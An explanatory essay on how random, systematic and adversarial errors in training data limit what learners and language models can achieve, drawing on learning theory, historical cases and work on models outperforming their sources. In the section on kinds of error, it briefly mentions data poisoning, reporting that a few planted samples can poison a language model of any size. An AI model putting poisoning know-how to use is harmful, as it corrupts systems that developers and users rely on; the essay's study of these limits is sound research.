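# Whether noisy or misleading training data limits what a learning system can achieve

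## What the question asks

"Garbage in, garbage out" is a saying from the early years of computing, meaning that a machine given faulty input produces faulty output. People now apply it to machine learning, claiming that a system trained on partly wrong text, measurements or answers can end up no better than its data. This sometimes happens, but in other cases more data is enough to overcome the errors. The question is when to expect each outcome.

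Word Histories' *'garbage in, garbage out'* (2022) dates the earliest printed use of the phrase to 10 November 1957, in an article about the US Army's computer programmers in an Indiana newspaper, *The Hammond Times*. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* gives the same date. William Mellin, one of the programmers, explained that the machine repeats a programmer's mistakes because it "can't think for itself". By 1961 a Virginia newspaper had extended the phrase from mistakes in the program to mistakes in the information. In December of that year a reader complained to the *Los Angeles Times* that data-processing people were using it as an excuse, and that a proper system should include controls to ensure correct results.

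Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, wrote in 1864 that people had twice asked him whether the right answers would come out if wrong figures went in, and that he could not understand the confusion behind the question. *Pray-Mister-Babbage problems* (quuxplusone, 2018) points out that he did go on to offer something like an answer. His engine could be built so that someone could stop it, turn its figure wheels to false digits, and still get a correct next calculation. Babbage thought this useless, since a locked glass case would keep meddlers away. Engineers have since made wide use of the general idea in error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a damaged copy.

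### The case against the saying

People have reached true theories from testimony that their contemporaries thought worthless. In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni published a book arguing that stones and lumps of iron fall to Earth from space. Most educated people dismissed such stories as superstition. Chladni had spent three weeks in the library at Göttingen, where he compiled reports of 24 fireballs and 18 witnessed falls (Marvin, 2007, *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*). The accounts closely resembled one another, though they came from many countries and centuries. The American Museum of Natural History's *Ernst Chladni and Rocks from the Sky* connects his conclusion that the witnesses were describing something real with his training as a lawyer.

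Chladni was right, though Marvin doubts that the book alone would have changed the prevailing view. Witnesses reported four new falls of stones between 1794 and 1798, and in 1802 the chemist Edward Howard published analyses showing nickel both in the iron masses and in the metal grains of the stones. The old reports had led Chladni to the theory, but a trusted check persuaded other people. A trusted check is information reliable enough in its own right to test the doubtful material against.

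Language models, the newer case, are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. These collections "inevitably" contain errors and half-truths, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Yet the leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Some models even surpass the people whose work they learned from. In the experiments of *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), language models predicted clean text only slightly worse after training that included a large share of incorrect data. Exam results are weak evidence by themselves, because they are partly due to later stages of training, but a system that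 could only reproduce its input would not perform this well.

### How training works

The rest of this discussion uses a small example. A rule assigns "yes" to whole numbers from 40 to 100 and "no" to those from 1 to 39. A learner has to find the rule using only a pile of paper slips, each showing a number and somebody's answer. In machine learning, a slip is called a training example, the answer on it is the label, and the person who gave the answer is a source.

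During training, the learner starts with a guess about where the boundary lies, compares the guess with the slips, and revises it when they disagree. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which have many adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of one movable boundary. When the network's output differs from the label, an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the error.

The aim is generalisation, which means giving right answers in cases that were not in the training data. A learner that merely copied its slips into a table would have no answer for a number without a slip, and it would repeat every mistake in the pile. A learner that has to draw a single boundary cannot copy every slip. If a stray slip says "no" for 63 while the slips for 62 and 64 say "yes", no boundary fits all three, and the learner answers "yes" for 63 despite the stray slip. This is the basic reason why errors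 in the data need not reappear in the output. They still can, because large neural networks are flexible enough to memorise exceptions as well as find rules.

A language model's first stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. Nobody has to write labels, because the label is whatever came next in the document. A false sentence is therefore as valid a label as a true one. If a document goes on to state a superstition, the superstition is the correct prediction, because pretraining measures only how well predictions match the text. The result is a base model, which developers then refine in further stages known as post-training.

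### What bad data can do to a learner

If 30% of the slips are wrong and every number turns up equally often, what the learner learns depends on how the errors arose.

Suppose the sources are careless, and each has a 30% chance of writing the wrong answer, whatever the number and independently of the others. A single slip about 63 is then right 70% of the time, but the majority of 21 slips about 63 is right about 97% of the time. Slips about neighbouring numbers also help, because they give evidence about the same boundary. With enough slips the learner still finds the boundary at 40, so the errors only increase the number of slips it needs.

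Suppose instead that the sources are sure of the answers up to 20 and from 81 on, and toss a coin for every number in between. Half the slips for 60 of the 100 numbers are wrong, so the overall error rate is again 30%. Every boundary from 21 to 81 now fits the pile equally well, and a million more slips would not change that. A learner that settles on the middle, 51, gets 89 of the 100 numbers right, and it could find the true boundary, 40, only by luck. Here the data impose a ceiling, a level of performance that the learner cannot exceed with more computation, more training or more data of the same kind.

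Suppose instead that the sources are careful but all believe the rule starts at 70. They write "no" for the thirty numbers from 40 to 69, so 30% of the slips are wrong again, but no slips contradict each other. The learner draws its boundary at 70, and every new slip confirms it. It gets 70 of the 100 numbers right and never improves, so learning a wrong target also limits what it can achieve. It matters which case applies, because conflicting answers from sources that toss coins at least show which numbers are in doubt, while a shared mistaken belief leaves no such sign. Fitting the slips more closely only makes the learner land on 70 more reliably. A trusted check is very useful here, since one verified "yes" for 55 is enough to show that the boundary at 70 is wrong, though it doesn't show where below 56 the true one lies.

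In practice, needing far more data can amount to a limit on what a system can learn, because data run out. If careless sources were wrong 49% of the time instead of 30%, the learner would need several hundred times as many slips to reach the same confidence, and that many may not exist. Many facts appear in only one document, and if that document is wrong, the learner has no other source to correct the error.

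### Kinds of error, and missing information

The careless sources produce random noise, meaning errors that are independent of one another and follow no learnable pattern. Chladni's inference depended on his witnesses' errors being roughly of this kind, because people in different countries and centuries who each made something up were unlikely to invent the same thing. His critics could reply that folk tales spread, in which case the agreement between witnesses is much weaker evidence.

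A mistaken belief that many sources share causes systematic error, meaning that many examples are wrong in the same way. Chladni and other physicists of his day made this kind of error when they inferred the size of a falling body from the size of its fireball and arrived at objects half a mile across or more. The witnesses had all seen a glow of ionised air around a much smaller stone, so collecting more reports would not have lowered the estimate.

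In adversarial corruption, someone chooses the errors to make the learner fail or learn something false. For example, a learner that puts the boundary at the lowest number with a "yes" slip works well on a clean pile. A saboteur who understands the method can defeat it by adding one slip, a "yes" for 5, however large the pile is. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) studies such an opponent in theory, an adversary who supplies the training examples and may insert a finite number of strings from outside the language that the algorithm has to produce. Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) gives a practical example, relaying a finding by the AI company Anthropic that a few planted samples can poison a language model of any size.

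Missing information is different from all of these, but it is easily confused with them because its effects can be identical. In the pile where sources tossed coins for the numbers from 21 to 80, throwing those slips away would leave only correct ones, but the learner would have exactly as little information about the boundary as before.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a result of this type for language models. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot work out from patterns in the data. Even if the training data contain no errors, a model whose probabilities are calibrated (roughly, they match how often things occur in the data) must state falsehoods at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear only once. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear once, a base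 model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but pretraining does not encourage this. So a false statement from a language model is not by itself evidence of false statements in its training data. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats gaps in the corpus separately from noise, factual errors and deliberate misinformation. MacTutor's *Charles Babbage Quotations* records Babbage's view that errors from "the absence of facts" are far more numerous than errors from bad reasoning on true data.

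### What a model can do and what it tends to say

It can also be hard to tell whether bad data have limited a system at all. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked several sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but unhelpful. The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that the training text makes likely.

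The largest model had learned what people write after the question about mirrors, but this doesn't show that it was unable to learn what mirrors do. Capability here means what a system can do when it is set to do its best, and its usual output may be much worse. Suppose a language model trains on the slips of the sources who believe in 70, and also on a few pages by the person who made the rule. If asked to fill in one more slip for 55, it will probably produce "no", because that is the answer on the slips. If asked what the rule's maker would answer, it might well produce "yes", because the common error shaped its usual output without reducing its capability.

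Some of the evidence fits this picture. Lin and colleagues found that using a different prompt, with no further training, significantly changed how often the largest GPT-3 model answered truthfully. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of error in base models, and say that post-training reduces some of the resulting mistakes, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But the distinction is hard to apply to a particular model. When a model gives a wrong answer, it may lack the ability, or nobody may have found the prompt or training that brings the ability out. Lin and colleagues concede that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer it does not give. A right answer can also be misleading evidence of ability, if the model has only memorised a well-known debunking.

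### Why "30% wrong" is not enough to go on

People often describe bad data with one number. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, for instance, uses η for the fraction of training examples with incorrect labels or factual errors. In the example of the slips, η is 0.3 whether the sources are careless, toss coins or share a false belief, but the learner can find the rule only if they are careless.

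Even when the kind of error is settled, the number may not be decisive. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, analysed a version of Twenty Questions in which the player who answers may lie up to a fixed fraction of the time, and the questioner must identify one of n objects with certainty. Below some threshold the questioner can always win, with a number of questions that grows only as the logarithm of n. Above it the questioner cannot win at all. The threshold depends on the rules:

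- If the lies may never exceed the permitted fraction at any point in the game, it is one half.
- If only the total at the end counts, so that the liar can save up lies and spend them together, it is one third.
- If the liar sees all the questions before answering any, it is one quarter.

A liar who lies 30% of the time therefore loses under either of the first two rules, but can always keep the questioner uncertain under the last.

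## What can be proved about learning from corrupted data

The questioner in Spencer and Winkler's game must be certain of the answer. A learner that sees a random sample of cases cannot be certain, because the sample may be unrepresentative. It also loses little by being wrong about cases that almost never occur, so theorists usually set a weaker standard. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires that, with high probability, the learner arrives at a rule that is wrong in only a small share of cases.

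Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the criterion with a customs official who has to learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During a training period, staff search every traveller thoroughly, and the official then settles on a rule. If judging 80% of travellers correctly is good enough, the tolerance, ε, is 0.2. If the chance that an odd run of travellers makes the training useless may be at most 2%, δ is 0.02. The guarantee holds only if later travellers are of the same kind as those in the training period, so it does not extend to a different border.

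With clean data, a learner needs only a modest number of examples. In the paper-slip example, suppose there are 100 candidate rules, one for each boundary from 1 to 100, and the learner must be wrong at most 5% of the time, with 99% confidence. It can look at 185 slips and keep any rule that fits them all. A rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time has less than a 95% chance of fitting one random slip, and less than a 1 in 13,000 chance of fitting 185. Even if the other 99 rules are all that bad, the chance that any of them fits all 185 slips is below 1%. But a single wrong slip can make this method fail, because there may then be no rule that fits every slip.

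### Random errors in the labels

Angluin and Laird assumed that the examples are undamaged but that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, where η is below one half. This models sources that mislabel examples through carelessness. Angluin and Laird's learner chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

To see why this works, take a candidate rule that differs from the true one in a fraction d of cases. In those cases it disagrees with the slip whenever the slip is right, which contributes d(1 − η). In all other cases it disagrees whenever the slip is wrong, which contributes (1 − d)η. The two add up to

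η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the slips, and every other rule disagrees with more. If 30% of the slips are wrong, the true boundary at 40 disagrees with 30% of them and a boundary at 50 disagrees with 34%. If 49% are wrong, the figures are 49% and 49.2%.

The learner has to detect this gap despite the chance variation in its sample. That variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many examples. When a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the gap narrows by the factor 1 − 2η, so the number of examples that suffices grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². With 40% of labels wrong, the factor is 0.2 and the number is 25 times what it would be with no errors. With 49% wrong, it is 2,500 times.

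For N candidate rules, the full bound is (2/(ε²(1 − 2η)²)) × ln(2N/δ). With the 100 boundaries and the same targets as before, it comes to about 7,900 slips with no errors, 198,000 with 40% errors and 20 million with 49%. These numbers are higher than necessary, as comparing 7,900 with 185 shows, and Angluin and Laird mention a tighter bound that Laird had already derived. Still, a finite number of examples is enough to meet any error tolerance above zero, as long as η is below one half.

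The same is true of many infinite sets of rules. A learner can master a set of rules from a finite clean sample exactly when the set's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every possible pattern of answers. Angluin and Laird report that exactly the same sets can be learned when the labels contain random errors. Such errors can make a rule much harder to learn, but not impossible.

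The learner does not need to know η in advance. Since the true rule disagrees with a share η of the labels and no other rule does better, the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules is an estimate of η. In Angluin and Laird's procedure, the learner first guesses that η is below 1/4, then raises the guess to 3/8, 7/16 and so on, using more examples each time, until the lowest observed disagreement rate falls clearly below the guess. This assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right.

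When η reaches one half, each label is as likely to be wrong as right, so every rule disagrees with half the slips and nobody can learn anything from them. Above one half, the labels carry information again, but they favor the opposite rule. Slips that are wrong 70% of the time look exactly like slips that are wrong 30% of the time about the opposite rule ("yes" below 40 and "no" from 40 up). If that rule is among the candidates, the learner will adopt it, and more data will only strengthen the evidence for it. A single verified label, such as "yes" for 90, is enough to choose between the two rules.

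When two different truths, each combined with its own pattern of errors, produce the same data, no amount of data is enough to distinguish them. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem.

### Errors that an adversary chooses

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes benign noise, where the errors affect all examples in the same way, from adversarial noise. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied an adversary that has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the learner's internal state. It controls each example with probability β and can replace both the input and its label. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any set of rules worth learning, no learner can guarantee an error below β/(1 − β) against this adversary. If the adversary controls 10% of the examples, that limit is about 11%.

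The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose the learner wants to know which berries are edible, and only two rules are possible. Under both rules, black berries are edible and green ones are poisonous. Under Rule 1, red berries are also edible and white ones are also poisonous, while Rule 2 swaps red and white. The learner receives a pile of berries labelled edible and a pile labelled poisonous. Eight ninths of the truly edible berries are black, and eight ninths of the truly poisonous ones are green. The remaining ninth of each group is red or white, depending on the rule.

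If Rule 1 is true, the adversary puts white berries into a tenth of the edible pile. The other nine tenths are genuine, and one ninth of those are red, which makes red a tenth of the pile as well. If Rule 2 is true, the adversary puts in red berries instead:

| Edible pile | If Rule 1 is true | If Rule 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 80%, genuine | 80%, genuine |
| Red | 10%, genuine | 10%, planted |
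| White | 10%, planted | 10%, genuine |

The learner sees only the colours and the percentages, which are the same in both columns. The adversary treats the poisonous pile the same way, so that pile always holds 80% green, 10% red and 10% white. Any fixed pair of answers for red and white berries includes at least one that is wrong under Rule 1 or under Rule 2. The learner then misclassifies one ninth of the edible or of the poisonous berries, and Kearns and Li require a low error rate on each. An adversary that controls more than 10% of the examples can produce the same piles by behaving honestly some of the time.

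This limit holds however many berries the learner sees and however much computing power it has. Corrupting 10% of the data does more harm here than 40% random error, because random mistakes would spread over all the berries and leave most labels for red ones correct, while the adversary concentrates all its corruption on the rare colours. If the piles are equally large, half of all the labels for red berries are wrong, and the learner can do no better on those berries than a coin toss.

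The exact limit depends on whether the learner may answer at random. If it may toss a coin each time it meets a red or white berry, it is wrong about half of them under either rule, and its error falls to about 5.6%. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives such a strategy, which tolerates nearly twice as much corruption for the same error when ε is small. A learner with fixed answers also needs more examples as β approaches its limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number needed grows at least as fast as ε/Δ², where Δ is the margin by which β is below the limit.

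Kearns and Li also show that a small amount of corruption does limited damage in this model when the learner chooses from a finite set of rules. Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples achieves an error below ε whenever β, the fraction of corrupted data, is below ε/4. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can therefore raise the learner's error to about 4% at most.

### Correcting for known error rates

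Labels are often wrong more in one direction than the other, even when no one has tampered with them. Suppose a clinic's records miss 30% of the patients who have a disease and wrongly list 10% of those who do not. Of every 100 patients with a certain symptom, 60 are ill. The records will list 42 of them as ill, plus 4 of the 40 healthy patients, for a total of 46. A learner that follows the majority of the records will predict "healthy" for patients with this symptom and be wrong 60% of the time.

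Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to repair this when the error rates are known. Training usually works by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction t fits a label. Write L(t, +) for the loss when the true label is "ill" and L(t, −) when it is "healthy". Let ρ₊ be the rate at which ill patients appear as healthy, here 0.3, and ρ₋ the rate at which healthy patients appear as ill, here 0.1. The aim is to find a corrected loss C that uses only the recorded labels, but whose average over the recording errors equals the loss on the true ones. That gives two equations:

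(1 − ρ₊) C(t, +) + ρ₊ C(t, −) = L(t, +)

(1 − ρ₋) C(t, −) + ρ₋ C(t, +) = L(t, −)

Multiplying the top equation by 1 − ρ₋ and the bottom one by ρ₊, then subtracting, removes C(t, −) and leaves

C(t, +) = [(1 − ρ₋) L(t, +) − ρ₊ L(t, −)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

The formula for C(t, −) is the same with plus and minus exchanged.

Let the loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For the prediction "ill", the corrected loss is −0.5 when the record matches and about 1.17 when it does not. Over the 100 patients, 46 × (−0.5) + 54 × 1.17 comes to 40, the number of healthy patients, whom the prediction gets wrong. The same calculation for "healthy" gives 60. The learner now predicts "ill", though it was trained only on the faulty records.

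The correction divides by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which magnifies the chance variation in the sample, so the number of examples needed typically grows as 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)². When both rates equal η, this is Angluin and Laird's 1/(1 − 2η)². The rates must add up to less than 1, a condition that also matters when a model is trained on rewards from a program that sometimes misgrades its attempts. On an artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

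If the rates are unknown, the method can fail completely. A clinic with perfect records, where 46 of 100 such patients really are ill, would produce the same 46 entries, but the right prediction there is "healthy". Nobody can tell from the records alone which clinic produced them, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else. Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates in their experiments by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on examples held back from training. They also mention work that doesn't require known rates but instead assumes mutual irreducibility, which means roughly that neither class looks like a mixture containing the other.

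When the error rate depends on the example, an average below one half is not enough to ensure that a learner finds the right rule by minimising disagreements with the labels. The errors must also be spread evenly enough. Angluin and Laird give a case with two items, a and b, for both of which the right answer is "yes". Item a turns up 10% of the time and its label is wrong 60% of the time. Item b turns up 90% of the time and its label is wrong 48% of the time. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while the rule "yes for b only" disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that minimises disagreements will keep getting item a wrong, however much data it sees.

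### Enough information, too much computation

The bounds on sample size don't include the computation needed to find the best rule. Angluin and Laird showed that even for simple rules of the form "yes if all of these conditions hold", finding the one that disagrees least often with the training data is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They avoided this search by testing each condition separately, which gave them an efficient learner for a large family of logical rules. For some other rules, nobody has found a way to avoid the search.

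The standard example is learning parity with noise. In this problem, a panel has 100 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of switches in a secret subset are on. The learner sees random settings of the switches, each with a report of whether the lamp was lit. If all the reports are correct, each one gives an equation, and slightly more than 100 are enough to find the subset by elimination, which adds equations together to remove the unknowns one at a time. A computer can do this almost instantly.

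Elimination breaks down when some reports are wrong, because adding equations also combines their errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman proved in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that if each report is wrong with probability η, the sum of s reports is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s. If a quarter of the reports are wrong, the sum of two is right 62.5% of the time and the sum of ten only 50.05% of the time. Elimination on 100 switches adds up dozens of reports, so its result is hardly better than a coin toss.

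The reports still contain enough information to identify the right subset, which will have the fewest disagreements once the number of reports is roughly proportional to the number of switches. But 100 switches have about 10³⁰ subsets, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. With the slips, a learner can improve its guess step by step because a boundary at 45 fits better than one at 60. In the lamp problem, near misses don't help the search, because a subset that is wrong by one switch agrees with the right one in exactly half of all settings, the same as a completely wrong subset.

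Blum and colleagues found an algorithm that is slightly faster than the exhaustive search. It collects far more reports than necessary to find useful sums with only a few terms, and its running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of switches. No one has proved that a fast method is impossible, so researchers treat this as an assumption. For example, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, can recover the secret. The problem is easier when only k of the n switches matter, but *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that every known algorithm for this version needs time that grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of k, even with unlimited examples.

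Enough computation would overcome this difficulty, so it is not a ceiling by the strict definition. But the noise has the same effect as a ceiling for any learner with a realistic amount of computation. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) extends the problem to programs that generate a sequence one symbol at a time, as language models do. A simple rule for choosing each symbol can make the last symbol a noisy parity of the input, and on the usual assumption, no efficient learner can then predict that symbol well from inputs and outputs alone. This construction is artificial, and nobody has shown that much of what people write about resembles it.

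### Reasoners who cannot agree how reliable a source is

A Bayesian reasoner starts with probabilities for the possible states of the world and revises them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that such a person will eventually learn the truth from informative signals, unless they gave it a probability of zero at the start. Two people who see the same evidence should therefore end up agreeing. But the argument assumes that they know how often the source is wrong.

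Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied people who are slightly unsure how reliable their source of information is. In a version of their example with numbers added, Ann and Ben want to know whether A or B is true, and both follow a source that repeatedly reports "A" or "B". Ann believes the source is right 70% of the time, and Ben believes it is right 72% of the time. Each also allows a tiny probability that its reports have nothing to do with the truth. At the start, Ann gives A a probability of one third and Ben gives it two thirds.

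Suppose that in the long run 70% of the reports are "A". Ann expected exactly this if A is true, so she becomes almost certain of A. Ben expected either 72% or 28%. After enough reports, chance can't explain the gap of two percentage points, so he concludes that the source is worthless and goes back to two thirds. If the figure had been 72%, Ben would have learned the answer and Ann would not. At every long-run frequency at least one of them fails to learn, and their beliefs stay about a third apart or more. Yet beforehand, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

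The general theorem is that in any case where people know how signals relate to the truth, introducing some arbitrarily small doubt about that relation can leave them in lasting disagreement. The theorem does not imply that every small doubt has this effect. Ben treats a two-point discrepancy as proof that the source is worthless, but he could have decided that he had slightly misjudged its accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in a standard class of cases, agreement survives if the probability people assign to a frequency falls quickly with its distance from the one they expect, as in a normal distribution, and breaks down if it falls slowly. They also show that beliefs can come close together and stay close for a long time before separating again, because the fine differences between the two people's models matter only in very large samples.

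People can also be unsure which conclusion a signal supports. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate for promotion with five papers there will impress her more than one with three. But if a candidate has 2,000, she will begin to doubt what she was told about the journal. More of the same evidence can therefore weaken a conclusion, because it also affects how reliable the source seems.

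### Which assumptions fail for text from the web

*Learning from Untrusted Data* points out that most theory in machine learning and statistics assumes the data accurately represent what the learner is supposed to learn. Theorems on noisy data relax this assumption but make others, several of which web text violates.

Angluin and Laird's guarantee requires errors to be independent. If a thousand websites copy a false date from the same encyclopedia article, they provide about as much evidence as one website, and counting them as a thousand labels makes the learner far too confident. The error rate must also be the same for every question, or at least below one half for each. Most people get most everyday facts right, but most of the text about a popular misconception, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, may be wrong. The misconception then corresponds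 to item a.

Angluin and Laird thought their model suited situations where a reliable process selects the examples and a separate, unreliable one labels them. But on the web, the same person chooses the topic and makes the claim. People write more about strange events and disputed claims than about ordinary ones, so even text with no false sentences can give the wrong idea of how often things happen.

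A corpus also consists mostly of positive examples, since it shows what people wrote and seldom marks what would be false. Kearns and Li proved that when a learner sees only one kind of example, even random noise can put a ceiling on its accuracy. If the learner sees only the edible pile, a tenth of the berries in it got there by honest mistake, and the learner does not know the exact error rate, it can face the same minimum error of about 11% that the adversary imposed when there were two piles.

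A more basic mismatch is that the PAC results measure success against the true rule, while pretraining measures it against the text. Ann and Ben never agree about A, but they come to agree almost perfectly on how likely the source is to report "A" next. Similarly, a language model can learn to predict very well what people write about a question even when the text doesn't settle the answer.

But some of the assumptions are too pessimistic for the web. Kearns and Li's adversary knows the learner's internal state and places every error where it does the most harm, unlike the millions of people who make ordinary mistakes. The slips and the berries are also anonymous, whereas a web page carries many clues about who wrote it and how carefully. Other pages may contradict the consequences of its claims, so a learner may be able to work out which sources deserve more weight. Even a simple majority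 vote among independent sources can be more accurate than any one of them. Web text can also contain trusted checks, such as calculations that anyone can repeat.

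## Models that outperform the people they imitate

According to a simple argument, a language model cannot outperform the people it learned from. Pretraining rewards it for predicting what they wrote, including their mistakes, so a perfectly trained model would write only as well as they do.

Yet some models trained purely by imitation outperform every one of their sources. The argument leaves out how much skill prediction can require, and it depends on the assumption that a model with many sources has to perform like one of them.

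### Predicting mistakes and making them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, answered the argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models. He supposes that the web contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, and anyone can work out 7,907 × 7,919 with a pencil. But a model reading the list sees 62,615,533 first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder. Similarly, the writer of a results section has seen how the experiment turned out, while a model has to predict the outcome before reading it.

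Yudkowsky makes the same point about errors. Someone who can predict which mistakes you will make must understand you very well, but need not be prone to those mistakes. He compares such a predictor to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws that govern their motion. Johannes Kepler later discovered from these records that the planets move in ellipses. An AI trained to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better the more accurately it could calculate where Mars would be. Training would therefore reward an understanding of planetary motion that Brahe lacked.

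These examples refute the claim that training stops rewarding improvement once a model reaches the human level. They don't show that a model will get further, because the text may not contain enough information. A comment on the online essay *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* gives the example of papers about a newly discovered species of bacteria, whose properties do not follow from anything in earlier papers. Earlier text is enough to predict some discoveries, though. Another comment cites Charles Darwin, who correctly inferred from the shape of an orchid that a moth with a long proboscis must exist. Nobody can predict purely random errors one by one. If careless sources get 63 wrong 30% of the time, the best possible prediction is a 30% chance that the next answer is wrong.

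Even when the information is in the data, extracting it can take too much computation, as in the lamp problem. Yudkowsky himself says that a GPT obviously won't factor large numbers. A model may also find an easier way to predict well. *If Anyone Builds It* cites studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. The book's judgment in early 2025 was that language models were "not quite there yet", though a later note adds that AI systems have begun to do new mathematical work. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, agreed in a reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a GPT should become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he pointed out that the training objective alone does not determine how a model does its most useful thinking.

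Even a skilled predictor repeats the errors of the people it imitates unless the prompt calls for something else. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), Tom Cunningham of the Integrity Institute imagines a model that has learned the motion of the planets better than any astronomer. If someone asks it where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as a person would, mistakes included. But it should give the true position when completing the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", because an observer would have written that down. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people in this way.

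### Many judges

A model can also outperform its sources without any deep insight if the sources make different mistakes. The mathematical basis is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose each juror chooses between two answers and is right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. The majority is then right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

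If three judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, 97.9%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

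The gain depends on the judges' independence. If all 101 copy one judge, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as that judge. If only 21 of the 101 vote as a block because they copied the same person, the majority's accuracy falls from 97.9% to about 71%. With a block of 41, it falls to 60%, because the other 60 almost never outvote the block when it is wrong.

Combining numerical guesses can also cancel individual errors. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* describes how Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a fair in 1906. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The essay concludes that a language model's ceiling is the wisdom of the crowd rather than that of any individual. But the median would not have removed an error that everyone at the fair shared.

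### Sampling as a vote

A language model doesn't automatically take a vote among its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when it does. In their setting, k sources answer questions, and each source is equally likely to have answered any given question. For a question x, source i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). A model with unlimited data and no restrictions on what it can represent learns the average of these distributions:

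f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)].

A reward measures how good each answer is. Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model's average reward over a set of test questions is higher than that of the best single source.

Their first result supports the argument that an imitator cannot win. If the model answers by sampling from f̄, each answer is in effect the answer of a source picked at random. The model's average reward is therefore the average of the sources' rewards:

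R(f̄) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)].

An average is never higher than its highest term, so a model that samples from f̄ never beats the best source, even if it has learned the distribution perfectly.

Suppose three sources answer the same three questions, and each always gets a different question wrong. Every source scores two out of three. A model trained equally on all three sources learns to give the right answer to each question a probability of two thirds. If it samples from those probabilities, it also scores two out of three on average, but if it always gives the most likely answer, it gets all three right.

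A setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer. It usually works by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. If the right answer is twice as likely as the wrong one, a temperature of 0.5 makes it four times as likely, so the model gives it 80% of the time. At 0.1, it is 1,024 times as likely, and the model gives it 99.9% of the time. Low-temperature sampling therefore acts as a vote among the sources. Zhang and colleagues proved that if always choosing the most common answer beats the best source, so does sampling at every temperature below some level. Low temperatures amplify common errors in the same way. If two thirds of the sources share a false belief, a model at a temperature of 0.1 repeats it 99.9% of the time.

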